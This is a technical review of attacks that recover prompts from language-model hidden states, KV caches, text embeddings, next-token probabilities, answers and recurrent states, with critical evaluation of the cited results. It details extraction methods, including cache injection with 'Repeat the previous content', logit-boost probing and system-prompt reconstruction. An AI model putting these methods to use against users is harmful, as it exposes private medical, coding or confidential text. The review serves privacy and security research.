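SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, speeds up the search by using gradients. It keeps a vector that stands in for the unknown token's embedding, and the gradient gives the direction to move that vector to bring the computed state closer to the observed one. After each move, SIPIT tries the vocabulary token whose embedding is nearest to the vector. If that token's state doesn't match, SIPIT rules the token out and continues.

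In the GPT-2 Small test, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens in an average of 28 seconds each, though the time varied a lot. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds per prompt, or about 8 milliseconds for each of the expected half a million trials. HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to find prompts with a similar effect, took even longer and recovered none. On prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SIPIT was only slightly slower with states from the last layer than with states from the first.

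One in ten prompts in this test was a string of random tokens. SIPIT recovered those too, which is good evidence that it reads the prompt from the states, because a method that relied on patterns in English would have failed on them.

Nikolaou and colleagues also ran SIPIT on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights stored in FP4, a 4-bit format. It recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens without error, in 112 seconds on average for Mistral and 549 for Llama. For both models it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per position, or roughly 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. They present this as a test of robustness to noise, which it is only if the candidate tokens were run through a more precise copy of the model. If the same 4-bit model produced both the observed and the computed states, rounding the weights caused no mismatch between them.

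*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to order the candidates. At each position the model ranks the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next, and the attack tries the most likely ones first. This cuts the average number of trials from half the vocabulary to about 100, and the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about 2 minutes.

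Thomas and colleagues also explain why an investigator can't require an exact match, even with the right weights. Computers round after every addition, so (x + y) + z can differ slightly from x + (y + z), and graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order. Different hardware adds further small differences. The attack therefore accepts the first token whose state lies within a tolerance ε of the observed one, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. If no token qualifies, it takes the closest. They set ε for each layer using 50 known prompts, then tested the attack on 1,000 others of up to 50 tokens, drawn from web pages newer than the models' training data. For Gemma-2-2B, the attack recovered every prompt exactly at all six layers tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered every prompt from the four shallower layers, 99.9% from layer 21 and 99.7% from layer 26. Smaller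 trials with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

The few failures came from accepting a token too early. When a prompt contained an odd line break or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high", the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one. The attack accepted the wrong token because its state fell within ε, and never tested the right token, which usually matched better. Searching the whole vocabulary every time would avoid this but take far longer. Nikolaou and colleagues write that the attack has to score every token before it commits to one, but the published algorithm stops at the first token whose state falls within ε.

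Recovery became less exact when Thomas and colleagues stored Gemma's weights in 4 bits. The best layer scored 0.88 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording and equals 1 for identical texts. This looks inconsistent with SIPIT's perfect score at 4 bits. One possible reason is that Thomas and colleagues' attacker compared states from the rounded model with states from the original, so rounding acted as noise.

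### Searching between the tokens

SIPIT checks a real token each time the stand-in vector moves, whereas Słowikowski and Majewski let the vector move freely for up to a set number of steps before they look for a token. They minimise the squared difference between the computed and observed last-layer states of GPT-2 Small. Once the vector has settled, they run the tokens with the closest embeddings through the model, nearest first, and keep the first whose state matches. If none matches, they keep the nearest token.

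With 1,000 steps and a list of 2,000 tokens, this method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and a list of 10,000 tokens, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer list, but they also doubled the steps and tested fewer prompts. In a separate test with the list fixed at 2,000 tokens, going from 250 to 2,000 steps raised exact recovery from about 14% to 84%, so the extra steps probably account for much of the gain.

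On 100 of the same prompts, SIPIT recovered every one at 0.65 seconds per token, while the continuous search recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token with the smaller settings and 96% at 30.6 seconds with the larger ones. SIPIT can stop searching as soon as it reaches the right token, whereas the continuous search often uses up its steps before it checks anything.

The continuous search failed mostly on ordinary words. The most frequent errors were on "the", "and", "of" and the comma, and in 417 of 542 errors the correct token began with a space, as most English words do in GPT-2's vocabulary. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common function words are packed closely together, so a small error in the vector can make a neighbour the nearest token. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbours, and the researchers suggest that a random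 password may be easier to recover than an ordinary sentence.

The explanation is plausible, but these counts only partly support it. Common words would top a list of failures even if every word failed at the same rate, and tokens that begin with a space make up a large share of English text. Each token's failure rate would be better evidence. Either way, SIPIT recovered the same function words from the same states, so the difficulty comes from this search method.

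### Recovering every position at once

Dong and colleagues adjust stand-in vectors for all the prompt's tokens at once. Their first method, Embedding Recovery, starts with a vector of zeros at every position and changes the vectors until they produce states close to the observed ones. It then replaces each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is most similar. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) uses much the same procedure to attack split inference.

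Embedding Recovery works on shallow layers. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, though, the gradients had already reached a size of about 10¹², and steps based on such gradients become erratic. The second method, Token Basis Selection, keeps the gradients small by writing each vector as a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed directions and adjusting the weights within limits. On 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, the two methods gave these results:

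| Layer (of 32) | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Token F1 measures how much the tokens of two texts overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100. It can stay high while exact recovery falls sharply, as it does for Embedding Recovery between layers 2 and 8, because a single wrong token in each prompt prevents an exact match.

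These rates are far below what token-by-token matching achieves at similar depths. The states still hold the information, so the loss must come from the method. An example from Dong and colleagues suggests where it happens. In "ex-boyfriend" the correct token was *friend*, but the attack returned *boyfriend*, whose embedding was the most similar to the recovered vector, and *friend* ranked third. Running the top three candidates through the model and comparing their states would probably have identified the correct token, and Dong and colleagues propose keeping several candidates as a future improvement.

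Their methods have handled much longer prompts, however. With the best settings, Token Basis Selection reached average F1 scores of 97.9 and 96.7 on the 25 longest prompts in each of two medical collections, using the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. On two collections of coding prompts, it reached 92.1 and 94.5. It recovered none of these prompts exactly, which is unsurprising for prompts this long. Even a method that got each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would recover a 4,112-token prompt perfectly only about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

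For the 4,112-token medical consultation, the score of 86.88 corresponds to roughly 540 wrong tokens. Many errors in such reconstructions are easy to see, such as words in Russian or Korean, or in one case a stray "Sony" in a sentence about the writer's former partner. Others are near-synonyms, which a reader could easily miss. Thomas and colleagues' attack takes about 2.4 seconds per token, so a prompt of this length would take nearly three hours, or longer if the time per token grows with the prompt. That seems acceptable for an investigator who needs the exact dose of a drug.

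Recovery with these methods also depends on the model. Token Basis Selection, applied to Qwen2.5-Coder, exactly recovered 64% of long prompts in one coding collection and 50% in the other. Dong and colleagues suspect that the constants Qwen adds to its queries, keys and values make the states easier to invert, but they did not test this. Under the same settings, the attack scored higher on Llama-3.3-70B than on the 8B model, though it took seven times as long.

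Recovery also depends on the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that one inversion attack on GPT-2 recovered every token of clinical notes written from a template, but only 65% of computer code and 63% of Wikipedia text. Such notes are so repetitive that guessing alone gets many tokens right, so a high recovery rate means little unless it is compared with the rate from guessing on the same text.

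### Reading a KV cache

Matching also works on a KV cache, because the cache has a separate entry for each token. Luo and colleagues tested three methods on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. They assumed an attacker, such as a cloud company, that can read the cache and has the model's weights.

The inversion attack uses algebra. A value is the layer's input multiplied by a known matrix, vᵢ = xᵢWᵥᵀ, so if the matrix has an inverse,

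xᵢ = vᵢ(Wᵥᵀ)⁻¹

At the first layer, xᵢ comes directly from the token's embedding, so the attacker can look up which token it belongs to. This worked almost perfectly on LLaMA-7B, an older model. Newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key and one value. Keys and values then have fewer numbers than the hidden state, so the matrix is not square and many different inputs would give the same value. At deeper layers, the attacker can at best recover a hidden state that already mixes in other tokens, and can't match it to a single token in a table.

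Luo and colleagues found one exception, LLaMA-3.2-1B, which uses grouped-query attention. Searching for the best-fitting input recovered nearly everything from its first layer. They attribute this to keys and values that are large relative to the hidden state. That explanation looks doubtful because the attack failed on the 3B model, where keys are a third of the hidden state's width by the published dimensions, compared with a quarter in the 1B model.

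The collision attack runs candidate tokens through the model and compares their cache entries with the stolen ones, as the earlier methods do with hidden states, so it needs no inverse. To save time, it tries likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and stops as soon as a candidate's distance from the stolen entry is more than three standard deviations below the batch average.

That rule sometimes accepts a wrong token, because the distances of wrong tokens roughly follow a bell curve and about 0.13% of them pass the threshold by chance. If the right token is 64th in the order, the chance that none of the 63 wrong tokens before it passes is 0.99865⁶³, or about 92%. Over 20 such tokens in a row, the chance of no mistake would be 18%. In an improved version, Collision+, the attacker first feeds known text to the model, measures how far apart right and wrong tokens typically fall, and sets the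 threshold accordingly. This made recovery nearly perfect at every layer whenever the attacker had the right weights.

A first-layer cache protects the prompt even less than these figures suggest. The model computes first-layer keys and values before any attention, so they depend only on the token and, for the keys, its position. An attacker can compare each entry with the whole vocabulary separately, so a mistake at one position does not affect the next.

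In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content." The model processes the cache as its own earlier context and often repeats or paraphrases it. The attack takes a single run and can still work after a system has deleted some cache entries to save memory. However, it needs the cache from all layers, and the output may contain errors that can't be detected from the output alone.

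The table gives ROUGE-L scores for all three methods. In the last two rows, the attacker had the weights of a different model, named in brackets.

| Target | Inversion, first layer | Collision: first / middle / last layer | Collision+: first / middle / last layer | Injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.32 |
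| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.83 / 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.36 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.23 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (LLaMA-7B) | 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B lack grouped-query attention. Luo and colleagues also designed KV-Cloak, a defence that scrambles the cache, but *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) recovers all the tokens, though not their order, from caches protected by KV-Cloak.

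The cache for one passage can reveal text that came before it. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a paper on reusing cached passages in new prompts, describes a test in which a family name appeared before a passage and the system kept only the passage's cache. When the model later used that cache to answer a question, it sometimes produced the name. This fits how attention works, since every entry above the first layer depends on the tokens before it. An attacker with only the passage's cache could probably read the passage from its first-layer values and then use the deeper layers to search for the missing earlier text. That search would be much harder because several tokens would be unknown at once.

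### When the investigator lacks the exact weights

Companies often fine-tune a public model on their own data and keep the new weights private. An investigator may then have only the public base model, so the states she computes won't match the observed ones even for the right tokens. The difference between the two models acts as noise in the comparison.

DeepSeek made LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled by training LLaMA-3.1-8B to imitate its reasoning model R1. Luo and colleagues call the collision attack on this model with the base weights "highly effective". That is fair for the first layer, where Collision+ scored 0.87, but at the middle layer Collision+ scored 0.12, less than the simpler version. A first-layer entry is computed with very little of the network, so differences between the two sets of weights have little effect on it. An attacker with the whole cache would naturally use the first layer,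 but one who receives only middle-layer states, as in split inference, cannot.

Dong and colleagues found a similar drop at the middle layer. They first identified the target's base model by training small networks to compress and reproduce the states of each known model. The network that best reproduced the target's states indicated its family, and this method almost always identified the right family for models derived from Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. They then fine-tuned a copy of the base model to imitate the target's states and inverted those states. Against a medical version of Llama-3, this attack scored a token F1 of 43 on mental-health prompts and 30 on coding prompts. The same kind of attack had scored about 91 and 76 with the exact weights of Llama-3. Scores were lower still, at 31 and 17, against Llama-3.1, which differs from Llama-3 through more extensive further training.

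The method fails completely between unrelated models, as the last row of the table shows. The failure comes from separate training rather than the mismatch of architecture that Luo and colleagues describe. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B have the same vocabulary and almost the same design, but Meta trained each from its own random start, so the same token produces unrelated numbers in the two models. An investigator therefore needs the right weights, or weights descended from the same training run, and knowing the design alone is no help.

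An attacker without any usable weights can train an inverter if she can send the target model her own texts and record the states. Dong and colleagues trained T5, a model often used for translation, to translate the states back into prompts. On short prompts like those in its training data, the inverter recovered 61% exactly from Llama-3.1, with an F1 of 97, which beats their own attacks that used the weights. On longer prompts of a different kind, it recovered 13% exactly. When they trained it on general requests and tested it on long coding problems, the output was mostly meaningless. A trained inverter also works better than those attacks when the model changes. One trained on the states of Llama-3.1 still reached an F1 of up to 79 on those of Llama-3. But much of what an inverter learns is what prompts usually look like, so it is least reliable on unusual ones.

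### Checking the result without the original

An investigator rarely has the original prompt to compare with her reconstruction. If she has the model's weights, she can run the recovered text through the model and compare the resulting states with the observed ones at each position. This check takes one run of the model and works however the text was recovered, including by a trained inverter or an injection attack. Anyone else with the states and weights can repeat it without having to trust the investigator.

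In the toy model, suppose the investigator accepts any candidate within a distance of 1.1 and tries *c* first for the second token. The state for *c c* is at distance 1 from the observed one, so she accepts it. The candidates for the third token then give (1.75, 0.75), (0.75, 1.75) and (1.75, 1.75). The state for *b* is closest to the observed (0.75, 1.25), at distance 0.5, so her reconstruction is *c c b*. Its mismatches are 0, 1 and 0.5, while the true prompt gives 0 at every position. The third token is right, but its state doesn't match because it includes half the state of the wrong second token.

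Słowikowski and Majewski saw the same pattern in 2,000 prompts on GPT-2 Small when they added up the squared mismatch from the first token onwards. For prompts they had recovered exactly, the total stayed around 10⁻¹¹ to the end. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising, ending about ten orders of magnitude higher. The tokens before the jump can be kept because their states still match. Everything after it is suspect because the search compared candidates that followed a wrong token with states that came from the original prompt. The investigator can go back to the jump, try the next-best token there and continue the search.

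A small mismatch does not prove that a token is right, since the wrong tokens that Thomas and colleagues' attack accepted were also within its tolerance. To check a doubtful position, the investigator can run the whole vocabulary there and measure the margin. If the chosen token's state is within half the margin of the observed one, either the token is right or the noise was larger than half the margin. She can estimate the usual noise from prompts she already knows, run on the same hardware and at the same precision if possible.

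With only a base model, the check is much less decisive, because even the true prompt leaves a mismatch. Someone without any weights can't run the check, but can still compare the number of tokens in the reconstruction with the number of states. Each token has one state, so a reconstruction with fewer tokens than states must have left something out. Dong and colleagues' trained inverter made this kind of error: it produced fluent text but sometimes dropped whole sentences, usually from the middle or end of a prompt.

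## Recovering an input from one vector, a recurrent memory or the model's outputs

Token-by-token matching needs a hidden state for every position in the prompt. An investigator may have only one vector for a whole text, the memory of a recurrent model, or the model's outputs.

The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers the case of a single vector, because it applies to the last-token state by itself. But their algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last-token state to future work.

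The theorem and the algorithm are easy to confuse. The paper's opening diagram describes the map from prompts to states as injective and adds that "SIPIT inverts it". In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) write that SIPIT reconstructs exact inputs from hidden activations, but they don't mention that it needs an activation for each token. The phrase "last-layer states" can cause the same confusion. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered prompts from GPT-2's last layer, but they had that layer's state for every token.

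In the toy model from the previous section, the prompt *c a b* left the last state (0.75, 1.25). The last token's embedding enters that state at full strength, the second token's at half and the first token's at a quarter. Since the embeddings contain only zeros and ones, 0.75 must be 0 + ½ + ¼, and 1.25 must be 1 + 0 + ¼. The third token is therefore (0, 1), or *b*, the second is (1, 0), or *a*, and the first is (1, 1), or *c*, so the last state identifies the prompt. But the margin has shrunk from 1 to 0.25, the least that a different first token can move the state. With 20 tokens it would be about 0.000002.

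A transformer has no such formula, so the investigator has to search. She can still test a complete guess by running it through the model, but she can no longer confirm the first token before looking for the second. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model's next token depends on a middle layer's hidden states at all positions, so that layer's last-token state alone isn't enough to continue the computation.

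### Guessing, comparing and correcting

People train a model, called an inverter, to reconstruct the text from the vector. Most of this work concerns text embeddings. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Search systems store these vectors in databases, and some organisations keep the vectors and discard the text because they believe this protects privacy.

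Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023, undermined that belief. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted it to two commercial embedding models. In the attack, an inverter writes a first draft from the target vector e. The attacker runs the draft through the embedding model to get a second vector, ê. A corrector then receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the draft, and writes a new draft (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025). For example, if the text mentioned warfarin and the draft mentions aspirin, the difference can help the corrector change the drug. The cycle repeats until the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, stops rising.

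The attacker needs only the ability to run her own texts through the embedding model, not access to its weights. Elaasar and Lopes trained an attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small with 8.8 million web passages, which took about 61 hours on five graphics processors.

Morris and colleagues recovered up to 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes recovered far fewer, even though their texts were only 60 to 80 characters long. The two results are not directly comparable, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections, followed only one draft at a time and tested on different kinds of text from those used in training. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitals, and the BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar the words of two texts are in context. Each row covers 800 texts.

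| Text | GTR-base (open model): exact | GTR-base: BERTScore | text-embedding-3-small: exact | text-embedding-3-small: BERTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 93.7 | 47.4% | 97.9 |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 92.5 | 24.5% | 95.1 |
| The same, reworded | 8.1% | 91.1 | 19.8% | 91.5 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 9.0% | 87.4 | 14.4% | 90.7 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 60.9 | 9.8% | 67.7 |

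### Why fluent output is no sign of success

In training, an inverter learns both how vectors relate to texts and which texts are common. When the vector doesn't determine a detail, the inverter supplies whatever usually appears there. Its output is equally fluent whether it has recovered a drug's name from the vector or filled in the most common one.

This makes the 47.4% for health-related instructions hard to interpret. Many of them follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which an inverter can complete with little information from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no control to separate the vector's contribution from the inverter's knowledge of language. One such control gives the inverter the vector of a different text and scores its output against the original. That score reflects what the texts have in common, so the vector's contribution is only the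 amount by which the score with the correct vector exceeds it. Exact recovery fell for all the embedding models tested when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning, which is a hint that familiarity matters.

The choice of score determines whether we can detect a reconstruction error such as changing "The patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily" to "The patient takes 50 mg of warfarin daily".

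- Exact match counts this as a failure, as it would any other difference.
- Token F1 combines the share of reconstructed tokens that are in the original with the share of original tokens that are in the reconstruction. Counting words as tokens, both shares are 7/8, so the score is 87.5 out of 100.
- BLEU looks at runs of one, two, three and four words. Here 7/8 of the single words, 5/7 of the pairs, 3/6 of the triples and 1/5 of the runs of four also occur in the original. BLEU multiplies these together and takes the fourth root, which gives exactly 50.
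- Semantic similarity compares the embeddings of the two sentences. It would probably be very high, since both are about a patient's daily dose of warfarin.

Token F1 ignores word order, so it can hide serious mistakes. "The patient takes warfarin not aspirin" and "The patient takes aspirin not warfarin" have a token F1 of 100. Their BLEU is 0 because they share no run of four words.

In the table above, exact recovery rates range from 8% to 47% even where BERTScores are over 90. A high BERTScore therefore supports a claim about a text's topic, but a claim about a dose or a name requires the exact-match rate for that kind of detail, which Elaasar and Lopes did not measure.

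### Vectors from an unfamiliar model

Vec2Text needs a new inverter for each embedding model, and later attacks reduce that work. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) summarises two of them. In ALGEN (2025), the attacker trains one inverter for her own embedding model, then uses a small number of leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the victim's embedding space to hers. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training in advance. A general language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model with them. She uses the returned vectors to keep improving a map between the two embedding spaces, and uses that map to score further proposals.

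Both attacks assume that the attacker can query the victim's embedding model, but someone who has stolen a database of vectors may not know which model produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which translates between two embedding spaces without needing any text whose vector is known in both. It relies on different models tending to arrange texts in much the same pattern. Each space has its own adapter, and a shared network maps both into a common space where the vectors of the same document nearly coincide.

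For one pair of models, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to the true ones, and the closest true vector belonged to the right document 95% of the time. Optimal transport, a standard way of matching two clouds of points, reached a similarity of 0.85 on the same task but almost never picked the right document, ranking it about 2,680th on average. The two methods had close similarity scores despite this large difference in accuracy, which is another reason to distrust that score on its own.

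An attacker could pass a translated vector to an inverter she already has. Because the translation is approximate, she would probably recover the document's topic more reliably than its wording.

### How much text one vector can carry

By the earlier count, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold at most 65,536 bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much of that capacity a language model can use. They placed one adjustable vector in front of a model's input, kept the weights fixed, and optimised the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568-token passages from books this way with over 99% accuracy.

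The model could predict some of those tokens without the vector, so Kuratov and colleagues counted the tokens it got right with the vector and subtracted those it got right without it. The gain was about 1,094 tokens. They also tried strings of random words, which a model can hardly predict, and the limit fell to 792 tokens. But the vector removed nearly the same amount of uncertainty from both kinds of text, about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 bits for random words. Its capacity was therefore roughly constant, at about 7% of the ceiling, and a book passage can be longer only because the model can guess more of it.

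The 99% accuracy was measured by giving the model the true preceding tokens at each step, which someone reconstructing an unknown text doesn't have. When Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, let the model continue from its own output instead, average accuracy on the 1,568-token texts fell to 40%. The standard deviation was 49 points, as one would expect if the model reproduced about four texts in ten completely and almost nothing of the others. In the failures they examined on several Llama models, the errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and the model then continued from that wrong beginning.

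Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the text one token at a time, moving on only when the model reproduced everything so far. With this method, the model perfectly reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens, or several pages, from a single vector with no help from the true text.

An investigator should not expect this of a vector she has found. The crammed vectors were optimised at length only to reproduce a text, whereas a last-token state is used to predict the next token and an embedding is used to compare meanings. The crammed vectors also do little besides trigger their text. When Tarasov and colleagues put one in front of a prompt, the model's ability to answer questions in its own words collapsed, even though the prompt still contained the original passage. They conclude that the vector steers the model through a memorised sequence and does not encode content that the model can use.

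### From next-token probabilities

Someone who can query a model but not open it may still receive probabilities for the next token. These carry nearly everything in the last-token state. The model has one output vector wᵢ of length D for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, and turns the last-token state h into probabilities by

log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

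log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ)·h

Each difference is a linear function of h. Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a state of only 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 well-chosen differences determine all 32,000 log-probabilities. In other words, the outputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. An investigator can solve for h if she has the output vectors. Otherwise, she still has h up to an unknown linear transformation, which an inverter can learn to handle.

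*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called PILS. An earlier method, Logit2Text, gave a trained inverter the full list of probabilities from a single step. PILS compresses each step to about D numbers, so it can use many steps. The model answers the hidden prompt, and the inverter receives one compressed vector for each token of the answer. Some services don't report the probabilities of unlikely tokens but let users boost a chosen token. An attacker can raise the boost until that token becomes the most likely, and the boost needed gives the difference in log-probability between that token and the one that was originally most likely.

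The table shows how often each method recovered a prompt exactly. The inverter was trained on general instructions but not on the other two kinds of prompt.

| Hidden prompt | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, PILS with 1 step | Llama 2 Chat, PILS with 64 steps | Llama 3 Instruct, PILS with 32 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General instructions | 23% | 24% | 51% | 33% |
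| Coding tasks | 17% | 3% | 60% | 22% |
| Conversational requests | 7% | 2% | 13% | 5% |

The one-step column is effectively a test of recovery from the last-token state alone. The trained inverter exactly recovered about a quarter of the prompts that resembled its training data and 2 to 3% of those that did not.

More steps help because a model tends to repeat or paraphrase its prompt as it answers. In one example from Nazir and colleagues, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" once the answer reached "fear". Some words became recoverable without being repeated or paraphrased. On coding tasks, an inverter trained on 16 steps improved from 23% to 57% when it received 32.

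Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, which Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute to its more thorough training in following instructions and in safety. Hidden system messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, were harder still, with token F1 scores between 34 and 38 before any further training. For the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, simply asking the model to repeat its prompt worked better than PILS. The best of several phrasings recovered 62% of coding tasks exactly, compared with 48% for PILS.

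### From the text of an answer

Many services return only text, and different prompts can produce the same text. When they do, no method can tell from the text alone which prompt was used. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both yield "2".

Longer answers reveal more. Ye and colleagues assume the attacker has the weights of the model that generated the answer, as she would with an open model, and they use that model to reconstruct the prompt. Giving it the answer directly works badly, with a BLEU of about 5 in a test on GPT-2, so they train an encoder to turn answers into vectors that the unchanged model can decode into the prompt. They first train the encoder to give similar vectors to different answers to the same prompt, which removes some of the variation caused by random sampling.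 They then train it on pairs of answers and prompts.

They tested the method on Llama 2 Chat, with one answer for each user prompt and eight for each system prompt:

| Score | User prompts | System prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| BLEU | 41.8 | 24.3 |
| Token F1 | 65.9 | 53.3 |
| Semantic similarity | 82.1 | 92.8 |
| Rating by GPT-4o | 74.5 | 94.2 |

System prompts look easier than user prompts on the last two scores and much harder on the first three. The method recovered only two of the 500 system prompts exactly (0.4%). Exact recovery was always unlikely because system prompts are long, but a token F1 of 53 means that much of the wording was also wrong. The reconstructions captured what each system prompt was for, but a similarity of 93 is little help in finding out whether a prompt contained a particular rule. Nazir and colleagues left similarity out of their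 own results because it tends to be high for every method.

Suhail and colleagues instead look for prompts that would lead to a similar answer. They let the target model continue from each token in its vocabulary, reverse the resulting texts, and train a new model from scratch to predict the previous token. After some further training on real prompts and answers, the new model reads an answer backwards and continues into the prompt. It needs one answer and no access to the target model's weights or probabilities. By design, it may return several prompts.

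Such prompts could help a developer find inputs that trigger a harmful answer, but they are weak evidence of what a particular user typed. A candidate prompt that produces the same text is much less likely to be the one the user typed than a candidate that produces the same hidden states, especially if the answer is short.

### Reading a recurrent state

A recurrent model's state sits between these extremes, since it is far larger than one vector but has no separate entry for each token. In Mamba, each layer updates its state s and produces an output y by

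sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for token t. Aₜ controls how much of the old state is kept, Bₜ controls what the token adds, and Cₜ controls which part of the state affects the current output. Information can therefore stay in the state for many tokens without affecting the output, and during that time it may not be detectable in the hidden states.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for such information with the Jacobian lens, a method first developed for transformers. They calculate how a small change in each number of a layer's state would change the last layer's hidden states, at the current token and later ones. Averaging these derivatives over 1,000 Wikipedia prompts gives a fixed matrix J. Multiplying a state by J, and passing the result through the model's own output step, produces a ranking of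 the vocabulary. The words at the top are the ones that the state makes the model more inclined to output. The lens has no training in writing likely text, so it can't produce a fluent invention as an inverter can. (Activation verbalisers, which do put a state's content into sentences, bring that problem back.)

One test prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". In Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion weights, the lens ranked *Seattle* first in layer 28's recurrent state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. *Seattle* was also readable in the hidden states at "Needle", but it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then came back at the last token.

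The pattern does not hold for every concept. When the prompt asked about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, *May* appeared in the hidden states near the end but never reached the top 100 in the recurrent state. The model still gave the correct answer, 5.

Wang and Reid scored the lens on six kinds of task in which the model must work out an intermediate concept that is not its answer. A score of 1 means that every such concept ranked first in some layer, and 0 that none ever reached the top 100. For Mamba-2 the scores were:

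| Task | Hidden states | Recurrent state | Both combined | Recurrent state, numbers shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
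| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

The last column is the kind of control that the embedding results lack. Shuffling the state's numbers destroys its content but leaves the method and the test words the same. Most of the score then disappears, except for poetry, where the gap between the original and shuffled scores is small.

These readings are limited as evidence about the past because the lens finds words the model is inclined to output, which can be words it has read or conclusions it has drawn from them. *Seattle*, for example, was never in the prompt. An investigator who reads it in a state can infer that the prompt had something to do with the city, but not that the prompt named the city. A readable word also may not affect the model's answers. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the lens's word directions from Mamba-2's state in each of the middle layers, all 37 previously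 correct answers stayed correct.

To test how well earlier words survive, they gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words already read were among the lens's top five in any layer. Over the last quarter of the list, when the models had read 60 to 80 words, the average count was 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for the smaller Mamba-3, or roughly one word in ten. For the hidden states of two transformers, Pythia and Qwen3.6-27B, the counts were 2.1 and 0.7. Those two models keep the earlier words in their KV caches, which the test left out, so their lower counts do not mean that they remember less.

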